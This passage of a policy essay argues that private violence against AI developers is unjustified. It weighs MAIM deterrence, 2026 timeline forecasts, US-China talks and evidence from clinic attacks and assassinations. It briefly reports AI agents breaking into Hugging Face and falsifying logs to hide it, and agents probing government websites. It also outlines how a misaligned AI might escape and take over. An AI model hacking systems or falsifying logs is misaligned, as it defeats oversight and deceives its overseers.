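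The same commenter reported that Russian dissidents mostly rejected violence, at least before the full-scale war in Ukraine. They reasoned that Putin's government was better at violence and that ordinary people would not support them if they started it. So even where the law had lost much of its moral authority, people with strong grievances found good reasons not to attack.

Parliament's war against Charles I is a harder case for Yudkowsky. The commenter who raised it argued that Parliament's authority came from its loyalty to established rules rather than its place within the state. Another reader worried that this reasoning would let anyone declare himself sovereign, as "sovereign citizens" do when they deny that the law applies to them. A third asked whether the British Crown lost its legitimacy over the American colonies only when it lost the war. Winning can't be the test of legitimacy,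 because any gang that won would then be legitimate. Unlike a self-declared sovereign, Parliament and the colonists acted through assemblies.

Another commenter asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act", given that technology companies have enough money to block regulation. The answer depends on what the law is refusing to do. If a sheriff stands aside while a mob attacks a family, the family may fight back, and the law itself usually allows this. Yudkowsky also accepts ordinary self-defence. His position concerns political violence, and he says that people who reject violence don't normally mean that nobody may punch a mugger.

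A legislature that declines to ban AI development has made a decision, perhaps a disastrous one, about a danger that experts dispute. This is different from abandoning someone to a mob. Corporate lobbying makes the complaint more serious, but it doesn't transfer the legislature's authority to whoever is most alarmed. One reply to the commenter added the practical point that private fighters who wanted to stop AI by force would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, among others, and that passing a law would be much easier.

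The objections based on Russia and the English Civil War show that legality does not always settle whether force is right. Yudkowsky granted this in 2023, when he wrote that not all lawful force is good and that one could make a case for John Brown. But the objections support organised resistance to a government that has become lawless. Someone who attacks an AI company in a working democracy acts without the backing of an assembly and has no settled rights to enforce, and his victim can't avoid the attack by obeying any known rule.

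### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Yudkowsky wants states to agree on a ban and then enforce it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a rival theory, that states might restrain one another without agreeing on much. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

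Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the fear a country would feel if its rival were close to building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, in which case everyone could die, or it could keep control and might be able to dominate every other country. Either outcome would threaten the first country's survival, so it would probably sabotage the project first. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race, because it would spend a fortune on a system that others would never let it finish. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

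Hendrycks and colleagues are as sceptical as Yudkowsky of a ban without force behind it. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a voluntary pause would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of cheating. But they think deterrence could work without lengthy treaty talks, as long as the major powers recognise that they are all exposed to sabotage. They want governments to state which projects they would treat as threats and how they would respond, starting with the least destructive measures. They also want governments to allow inspections so that ordinary AI services are left alone. They think military strikes would probably be unnecessary. The standoff would be temporary, and countries might later develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

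Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, just as people who analysed mutual assured destruction were not advocating nuclear war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise presents the theory largely as a forecast of what frightened great powers will do. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states improve their capacity for sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the theory by arguing that states would be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right safeguards could turn this impulse into stable deterrence.

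History gives some reason to doubt such forecasts. The American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as evidence that a rising rival can tempt leaders into preventive action. Yet the United States held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and no nuclear war followed. Leaders may tolerate more danger than the theory predicts, and a preventive attack that seems unavoidable may prove unnecessary.

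MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the theory against the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear limit, a way to see when a rival has crossed it and a believable threat. The biggest flaw it finds is that the theory lacks a clear limit that governments could monitor. AI abilities improve gradually, so no single step may look serious enough to justify a response. A foreign government would also struggle to see what a rival's developers had achieved. Under the theory, states could address this by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

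MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. In war games its analyst describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. A delay might not deter a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten things unrelated to AI. That would be deterrence by punishment rather than by making the project fail, and it would carry a much greater risk of war. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the chips and computing power needed for advanced AI, where governments could see a violation more easily. MIRI is Yudkowsky's organisation and has a competing proposal to promote, but this criticism doesn't depend on his views about extinction.

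Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, and considers deterrence especially important if strong evidence emerges that a catastrophe is imminent. But it warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If countries learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of a military attack would remain, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". It also expects deterrence to slow AI development but not to halt it permanently.

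AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that mutual assured destruction depends on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone, because of what it believed the rival was about to build. This makes MAIM harder to defend as lawful, since the state would have only an intelligence report and a forecast to justify sabotaging a rival's laboratory, rather than an attack it had already suffered.

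MAIM is therefore a theory about force by states, but not necessarily about lawful force. No treaty would authorise the sabotage, and each government would decide for itself when it was justified. MAIM could meet some of Yudkowsky's standards, since the force would come from a few known sources and clear warnings could make it fairly predictable. But secret sabotage would not be announced or open to challenge, and a government might not know how to avoid it if its rivals kept changing what they counted as a threat. An agreement on limits and inspections would fix much of this, but it would also make MAIM similar to the treaty it was meant to do without.

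The theory does not justify private attacks. Deterrence works only if governments know who is threatening them and what would make the threat stop. An individual cannot offer a credible bargain or promise that others like him will keep it. If rival powers already expected sabotage from each other, a private attack could be even more dangerous than it is now, because a government might blame a rival and retaliate.

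## Whether the danger is imminent and cooperation hopeless

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument for violence are forecasts that AI will kill everyone soon and that laws and treaties will not stop it in time. In the autumn of 2026, the evidence that very powerful AI may arrive soon became much stronger. At the same time, the United States and China began to discuss the danger, and several companies said they wanted to slow down. However, no government or company has agreed to a binding limit on what it may build.

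### How soon superintelligence might arrive

The biggest recent change in forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with the research, which people still directed.

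In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is hard to reconcile with only a doubling in the speed of progress. Either the staff overestimate how much the model helps them, or something other than their labour limits how fast the models improve.

The report changed the minds of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029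 to mid-2028. In August the group shortened its timelines only slightly.

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

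Most of the group's methods gave dates in 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. But these methods draw heavily on data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Before the report, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why their model had been so wrong.

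Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster too. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public to take an alarming conclusion partly on trust.

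Other readers of the report disagreed about what it implied. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

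Broader groups of forecasters expect a longer wait, though their latest published figures are older than METR's report. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as its date for the first general AI system. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's demanding definition requires AGI to beat nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects differences in what forecasters were asked to predict rather than disagreement about the same event.

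Forecasters who predict later dates have been less accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but it doesn't show that progress will continue at the same rate until AI can do everything a researcher does. Forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well for 18 months may be less accurate about when AI will master the last and hardest parts of the job.

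### How likely catastrophe is

Creating an AI that is better than any human at AI research would not by itself kill anyone. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was between 5% and 10%, depending on the question's wording. Eliezer Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

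In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that building superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Jakub Kraus found the book intriguing but unproven in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). His first question is how hard alignment is. The book compares AI training with evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who also crave ice cream. Kraus replies that engineers can stop AI training halfway, test the results and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. He also expects AI to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is both capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

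Kraus then asks whether a misaligned AI would win. It would need to steal a copy of itself, escape notice and obtain weapons, and better security could make each of these harder. Other AI systems might also oppose it, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to side with it against people. Finally, Kraus asks what would happen before the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone, so that methods tested on the weaker AI fail on the stronger. If abilities grow more gradually, developers could learn from each generation. Kraus does not conclude that the danger is small. He writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

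The hacking incidents of 2026 bear on all three questions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Pessimists can rightly point out that the systems did something nobody wanted and concealed it, while optimists can rightly reply that people discovered the break-in, nobody died, and the public got the kind of early warning that Kraus expected. The incident makes misaligned behaviour harder to dismiss, but it is weak evidence about whether a much stronger system would be caught.

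Short timelines also make catastrophe more likely, because they leave less time for safety research. Mowshowitz had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. But he thought humanity was unlikely to lose control of its future that year.

### Why a forecast is not an imminent attack

The law usually requires a threat to be imminent before anyone may use force against it, and even philosophers who reject that rule require force to be necessary. A person who sees an attacker raise a knife needs only one short inference to conclude that they are in danger. The forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on four steps: a superhuman AI researcher arrives soon, it quickly leads to superintelligence, the superintelligence has the wrong aims, and it defeats every attempt to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have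 happened, ends up with about a 6% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each step 90% ends up with about 66%. Informed people can hold either set of estimates, and no observation available today would settle which is right.

The shortest forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development. To prevent that outcome, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An attacker who cites their date as a reason to give up on cooperation draws the opposite conclusion from theirs.

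The best reply is that waiting for certainty may mean waiting too long. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that a superhuman AI might conceal its plans until it was ready to act. A knife attack becomes more obvious as it gets closer, but the danger from such an AI might look the same a week before it acted as it did a year before. If so, requiring the danger to be as visibly imminent as a knife attack would in effect forbid any defence.

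That reply is sound as an argument for acting on a risk before anyone can prove it. Engineers who think a dam has a 6% chance of bursting this week should tell the authorities to empty the valley without waiting for a crack to appear. But how certain we need to be before acting depends on how much harm the act would do if the forecast were wrong. A government that paused AI development unnecessarily could lift the pause. The pause might delay a useful medicine for sick people, but officials can weigh that harm in public and change course. Nobody can undo a killing, so a forecast strong enough to justify a law may still be far too weak to justify an attack.

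Mowshowitz adds that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than we may have, or if it presumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Someone who commits a violent crime because they think the end is a year away has made the second kind of plan.

### Why pessimists expect cooperation to fail

The first reason for pessimism about cooperation is the rivalry between the United States and China. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese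 models. A government that believes this will see a mutual halt as giving up its protection. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Trump has also refused to slow AI himself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, a word his administration now uses for AI in general. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

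Commercial incentives push in the same direction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, but METR found that Anthropic was speeding up while it prepared to sell shares to the public. This is the problem that pessimists describe, though Amodei was not necessarily being hypocritical, since he had asked for everyone to slow down together. The wider economy has a stake too. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, the stock market fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate him. It's hard to imagine Trump agreeing to stop the purchases that Nvidia's value depends on.

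Even governments that wanted an agreement would have to check that the other side was keeping it, which could be hard. METR's researchers had a willing host and weeks of access to sensitive data at Anthropic, and they were still uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw. Inspectors in a rival's laboratory would get less help and meet more suspicion. A rival might also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

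On this evidence, a binding halt before 2028 seems unlikely. But the argument for violence requires more than that, because premise 4 permits force only when nothing else will work.

### What governments and companies have done

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the talks and the channel in its own statement, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November the two countries would also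 use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI, though he expected them to keep competing.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. This is broader than a similar understanding that President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But no written statement from the meeting includes the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or what counts as a major military action.

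None of this limits how powerful an AI anyone may build. The incident channel may require more than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that made companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Governments that wanted to enforce a treaty on superintelligence would need similar systems. Two American states have already started to build reporting systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though neither law forbids anyone to build superintelligence.

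Trump has denounced AI regulation in his speeches. After the Shenzhen meeting, however, he said that both he and Xi wanted it, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This inconsistency makes him an unreliable partner for reformers, but it also makes his opposition weak evidence that reform is hopeless. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

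The companies have talked about cooperating more than they have acted on it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry and then cooperation among governments. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, the White House accord gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. That permission matters because competitors who agree to slow down can break competition law, but a president's approval does not legally exempt them.

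In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of what Mowshowitz called alignment failures. By late November it had released a newer version, Astra 6.2. Contrary to the simplest version of the race argument, OpenAI gave up an advantage over its rivals for a time because a model was unsafe. Pessimists can fairly reply that the pause was brief and that OpenAI decided for itself when to end it. OpenAI has since published a measure of how its training has improved and proposed that the industry use it to pace development, Mowshowitz reports.

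Some politicians also support restrictions. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that people could control something a thousand times smarter than they are. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily. The backers later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about the technology, was surprised by how sensible some politicians turned out to be.

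The argument for violence also doesn't account for how evidence for premise 2 can strengthen or weaken premise 3. The same events that make the danger look closer have made people more willing to cooperate. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of incident that Triolo expects the new channel to cover, and METR's report prompted fresh calls for a pause. Alarming news can also hurt cooperation, because a government that expects superintelligence next year may race harder to get it first.

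### What an effective treaty would require

Pessimists say governments will never sign an agreement like MIRI's draft treaty. In Yudkowsky's short version, countries would collect the expensive, specialised chips used for AI in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research aimed at superintelligence. The draft is designed for countries that distrust each other, so inspectors would track the chips and check how they were being used.

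This design avoids part of the verification problem because inspectors would look for chips and would not have to judge AI systems' abilities, which METR tried to do at Anthropic. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

The advantage may not last. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was many years behind. Researchers also keep finding ways to train a given system with less computing power, so a limit that is safe today could become too high. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think it would work technically if countries adopted it now, but they acknowledge that better training methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Their work is good evidence that cooperation is technically possible,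 but not that governments will choose it.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the main historical test of whether rivals can restrain a dangerous technology. The first attempt failed when the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Three years later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb. A pessimist in 1949 could have said that cooperation had been tried and was hopeless.

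In 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The forecast proved wrong partly because governments acted on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and almost every country has joined it. South Africa built bombs and later dismantled them. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated even though they hated each other, because neither country's leaders expected to enjoy a nuclear war.

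One common objection is that this followed two enormous shocks, the bombing of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to war. AI has caused nothing comparable, and an AI disaster big enough to frighten every government might leave nobody to sign a treaty. That difference is serious, but the timing after Cuba is encouraging. Within eight months the superpowers agreed to install an emergency hotline, and within ten they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Governments can move quickly once they are scared, and the AI incident channel resembles the hotline, which was the first of these steps. The wider treaty took another five years, and people who expect dangerous AI soon think they do not have that long.

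Critics also object that AI is worth far more money than nuclear weapons. Only governments buy bombs, whereas AI already earns companies tens of billions of dollars a year, and a country that gave up better AI could lose medicines and economic growth as well as military power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a smaller version of this problem by promising its members access to peaceful nuclear energy. MIRI's draft would similarly preserve today's safe uses of AI. Countries would then lose less by agreeing, but nobody can be sure that this would be enough to persuade them, because the most profitable systems may be the ones the draft would forbid.

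Another difference helps the pessimist more than either of these. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested bombs keep them, and the superpowers went on to build tens of thousands. The treaty mainly stopped other countries from catching up. A ban on superintelligence would require the countries in the lead to stop, and it would fail if even one country defected as North Korea did. The world has survived a few countries building bombs outside the treaty, but on the pessimist's assumptions it would not survive one country building superintelligence.

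The nuclear record suggests that rivals who distrust each other and have already failed once can still cooperate, though it does not show that an AI treaty would succeed. Anyone who thinks cooperation on AI is hopeless has to point to particular obstacles, and several of these could change. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the Republicans lost ground in the 2026 midterm elections, and a frightening incident could change opinion in Beijing and Washington within weeks.

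### The dilemma for the argument

If governments can still be persuaded to stop dangerous AI in time, violence is unnecessary and might destroy the chance of persuading them. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that effective control of AI would require cooperation between the United States and China, and that China's government would probably refuse to deal with any movement associated with private violence. The essay offers no evidence for this prediction, and China negotiates with the American government rather than with campaigners. But violence would give officials in either country who oppose a treaty a reason to call its supporters dangerous.

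Pessimists usually say that cooperation is impossible because no company or country will stop while its rivals continue. If that is true, one person's attack on any of them wouldn't stop AI development either, because the others would continue.

Someone could object that this leaves out the most likely case, in which cooperation is improbable but possible. An attack would then have to raise the chance of an agreement by enough to justify the harm. There is little evidence from 2026 that attacks do this. That year's steps towards cooperation followed incidents caused by AI systems, company disclosures and ordinary diplomacy. The April attacks came before these steps, but none of the accounts of the dialogue, the accord or the companies' pauses gives them as a reason.

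The one remaining argument for violence is that attacking a developer might at least buy time. Short timelines make this argument more tempting, because six extra months matter more when the danger is a year away than when it is thirty years away. Whether private violence could produce such a delay depends on how quickly AI developers recover when they lose people or equipment.

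## Whether attacks would slow AI development

Replaceability is the degree to which other people, firms or countries take over the work when one of them stops. If AI developers are highly replaceable, an attack on one harms the victim but hardly changes when superintelligence arrives.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that the people and companies developing AI are replaceable at every level. If the head of Google DeepMind decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the company down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy its unused chips, because buyers already want more chips than Nvidia, the main supplier, can sell.

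Yudkowsky thinks no individual researcher is essential to AI development, because none of them holds a secret on which it depends. If a researcher about to make the next discovery died in an accident, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Many AI researchers similarly argue that giving up their own salaries would achieve little because others would take their jobs. Yudkowsky thinks they are right about that, whether or not it excuses them.

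Something similar to these thought experiments happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. The episode suggests that companies are easier to replace than leaders, since the staff pressed for Altman's return but most of them would have continued the same work for a richer employer if OpenAI had collapsed.

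The events of 2026 are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence. OpenAI's pause in training that September did not stop its rivals, and METR reported the next month that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled over the year. The firebombing of Altman's home in April did not visibly interrupt OpenAI's work, but it injured nobody, so we can infer little from it about the effects of a more serious attack.

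Yudkowsky adds that removing 5% of AI research would give everyone less than 5% more time, because researchers work in parallel and some steps have to follow others however many people there are. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, and superintelligence is two years away, permanently losing 5% of the researchers would delay it by about 19 days. The delay would be about five days if companies filled the empty posts after six months. The square root is an assumption, and nobody knows the true relationship.

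He asks whether news of his own arrest would convince critics that superintelligence would never happen. The question is effective against anyone who thinks one attack would end the danger, but someone who hopes only for a delay can easily answer no.

### What a delay would be worth

Yudkowsky's own account allows that attacks could delay a discovery by a few months. If researchers need 25 months to solve alignment and superintelligence is 24 months away, one extra month would save everyone. Nobody can know in advance whether a given month will be decisive, but each has some chance of being so. Extra months could also be decisive for diplomacy, since the test-ban treaty came less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

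This is a good argument for wanting more time. Anyone using it to defend an attack would also have to show that the attack would delay the world's most advanced AI work, and that people would use the extra time better than they would have used the time they already had.

Delaying one company is not enough, because the danger begins when the first project succeeds. Suppose the leading company would build superintelligence in 24 months and its closest rival in 26. Even if the leader closed permanently, superintelligence would arrive only two months later, and the delay would be shorter if the rival hired the leader's staff and attracted its investors. Closing a company further behind would not delay superintelligence at all.

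Passing the lead to another company could also make the outcome worse. A company that is two months ahead can spend those months on safety tests without losing its place. If it closed, the new leader might be less careful, or might have a competitor close behind and feel unable to wait for tests.

A company that was attacked may also make up the lost time later. While it recovered, others would keep designing better chips and finding more efficient ways to train AI, so it might resume work faster than before. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that talent and money would move to more secure places, and that leaders who feared for their lives would hurry to finish. The paper offers no evidence that fear would have this effect, and a frightened executive might resign instead, though the company would then appoint a replacement.

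Much alignment research takes place inside AI companies, and diplomacy depends on governments. An attack that damaged either could therefore reduce progress on safety, even if it gave the world more time.

A pause that governments agreed to and enforced would stop the leader and its rivals together, and governments could decide beforehand how researchers and diplomats should use the time. The value of delay is therefore a strong reason to campaign for a pause, but a much weaker reason to attack one of several competitors.

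### Attacks on equipment

A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asked why the essay assumed that attackers would choose researchers rather than the equipment AI depends on, and added that loose groups often have advantages over large states. The question about equipment is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's examples, most of which concern people, because a company can usually replace an executive faster than a large installation.

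But equipment is replaceable too. Developers have it in many places, under different owners and governments, and are constantly adding more. A company that lost some could move its most important work elsewhere or rent capacity. Governments that consider AI vital to their security would help to rebuild and protect it. Being good at avoiding capture doesn't give a small group the power to stop an international industry. In the war games that MIRI described, the United States and China sabotaged each other with far greater resources, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

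The damage might also extend beyond AI. Hospitals and emergency services share computing facilities with AI companies, so an attack on equipment could kill people with no connection to AI, even if the attacker chose equipment to avoid killing anyone.

### Violence against abortion clinics

Nobody has measured how attacks affect AI development, but economists have studied attacks on abortion providers, where many of the attackers regarded abortion as mass murder. Between 1973 and 2003, opponents of abortion committed more than 300 acts of extreme violence against American providers, including arson, bombings and murders. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010) compared abortions, providers and births in 140 counties before and after each county's first attack, using other counties to allow for national trends.

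In those counties, the number of providers relative to the population fell by 6–9% and the abortion rate fell by 8–9%. Both declines lasted for several years. They were no larger where an attack had caused more expensive damage, which suggests that they resulted partly from fear and not just from the loss of a building.

However, abortions in counties within 50 miles rose by enough to offset about 65% of the fall in the attacked counties, and the margin of error includes a complete offset. Births are a better measure of the overall effect because officials record them by where the mother lives, so a woman who travelled for an abortion adds no birth to her home county's figures. Births in the attacked counties were about 1% higher from seven to 11 months after the attack, and then returned to normal. This amounted to about 5,700 extra births, compared with an estimated 46,000 to 70,000 fewer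 abortions in those counties in the following year. Jacobson and Royer conclude that the attackers ultimately failed to obstruct the market for abortions, although they imposed high costs on patients and staff.

The attackers failed in their own goal of ending abortion, but someone who believes that abortion kills a child might still count each extra birth as a life saved. A person who fears superintelligence can't count partial success this way.

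The study may understate the effect of attacks. It compares attacked counties with the rest of the country, so it would miss any fear that spread to providers everywhere. It also found much larger declines after murders and attempted murders, but that estimate is based on only three attacks, and Jacobson and Royer warn against inferring much from it.

AI companies probably resemble the largest clinics most closely. Among clinics that performed 400 to 999 abortions a year, the number of providers relative to population fell by about a third after an attack. The number of clinics that performed 1,000 or more hardly changed, perhaps because they could afford repairs and extra security. AI companies are far richer than any clinic, and their work can move much further than 50 miles. However, an AI company has fewer substitutes than a clinic did, because only a few companies can build the most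 advanced AI. But patients needed another clinic within weeks, whereas a rival AI company would still be dangerous if it took another year to build the same technology.

### Assassinations of national leaders

Killing one person sometimes changes what an institution does. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) identifies 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. It compares the leaders who died with those who survived in the 251 attempts where the attacker used a weapon. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, because attempts are more common in troubled times. Whether a leader survived often depended on luck. Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall in 1939 because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he left early to catch a train. The bomb would probably have killed him if he had stayed another 13 minutes.

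When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than when the autocrat survived the attempt. The gap was still there ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no measurable effect on the country's political institutions.

About three quarters of the attempts failed, and some evidence suggests that autocrats who survived slightly tightened their hold on power. Jones and Olken estimate that the average attempt, whether it succeeded or failed, had roughly no effect on democracy. An attempt on an autocrat raised the chance of democracy by about three percentage points on one measure and had essentially no effect on another. These averages are less reliable than the main result because they depend on a comparison with years in which there were no attempts. The deaths of leaders also seemed to intensify some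 moderate conflicts already under way.

Jones and Olken's explanation is that autocrats have the power to change policies and institutions, while elected leaders are constrained by legislatures, courts and voters. The heads of AI companies seem closer to elected leaders in this respect. Most answer to a board and investors, and even a founder who firmly controls his own company doesn't control its competitors. A dictator's death can also allow people to act on a widespread wish for democracy that he had suppressed. There is no sign that the boards and investors of AI companies want to give up on AI and are being held back by their chief executives.

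Jones and Olken studied governments and did not examine whether losing a company's leader delays a technology, so the comparison is loose. Their results do count against the claim that individuals never matter, but they also show why an attacker can't assume that removing someone prominent will have the effect he wants.

### The Lemóniz nuclear plant

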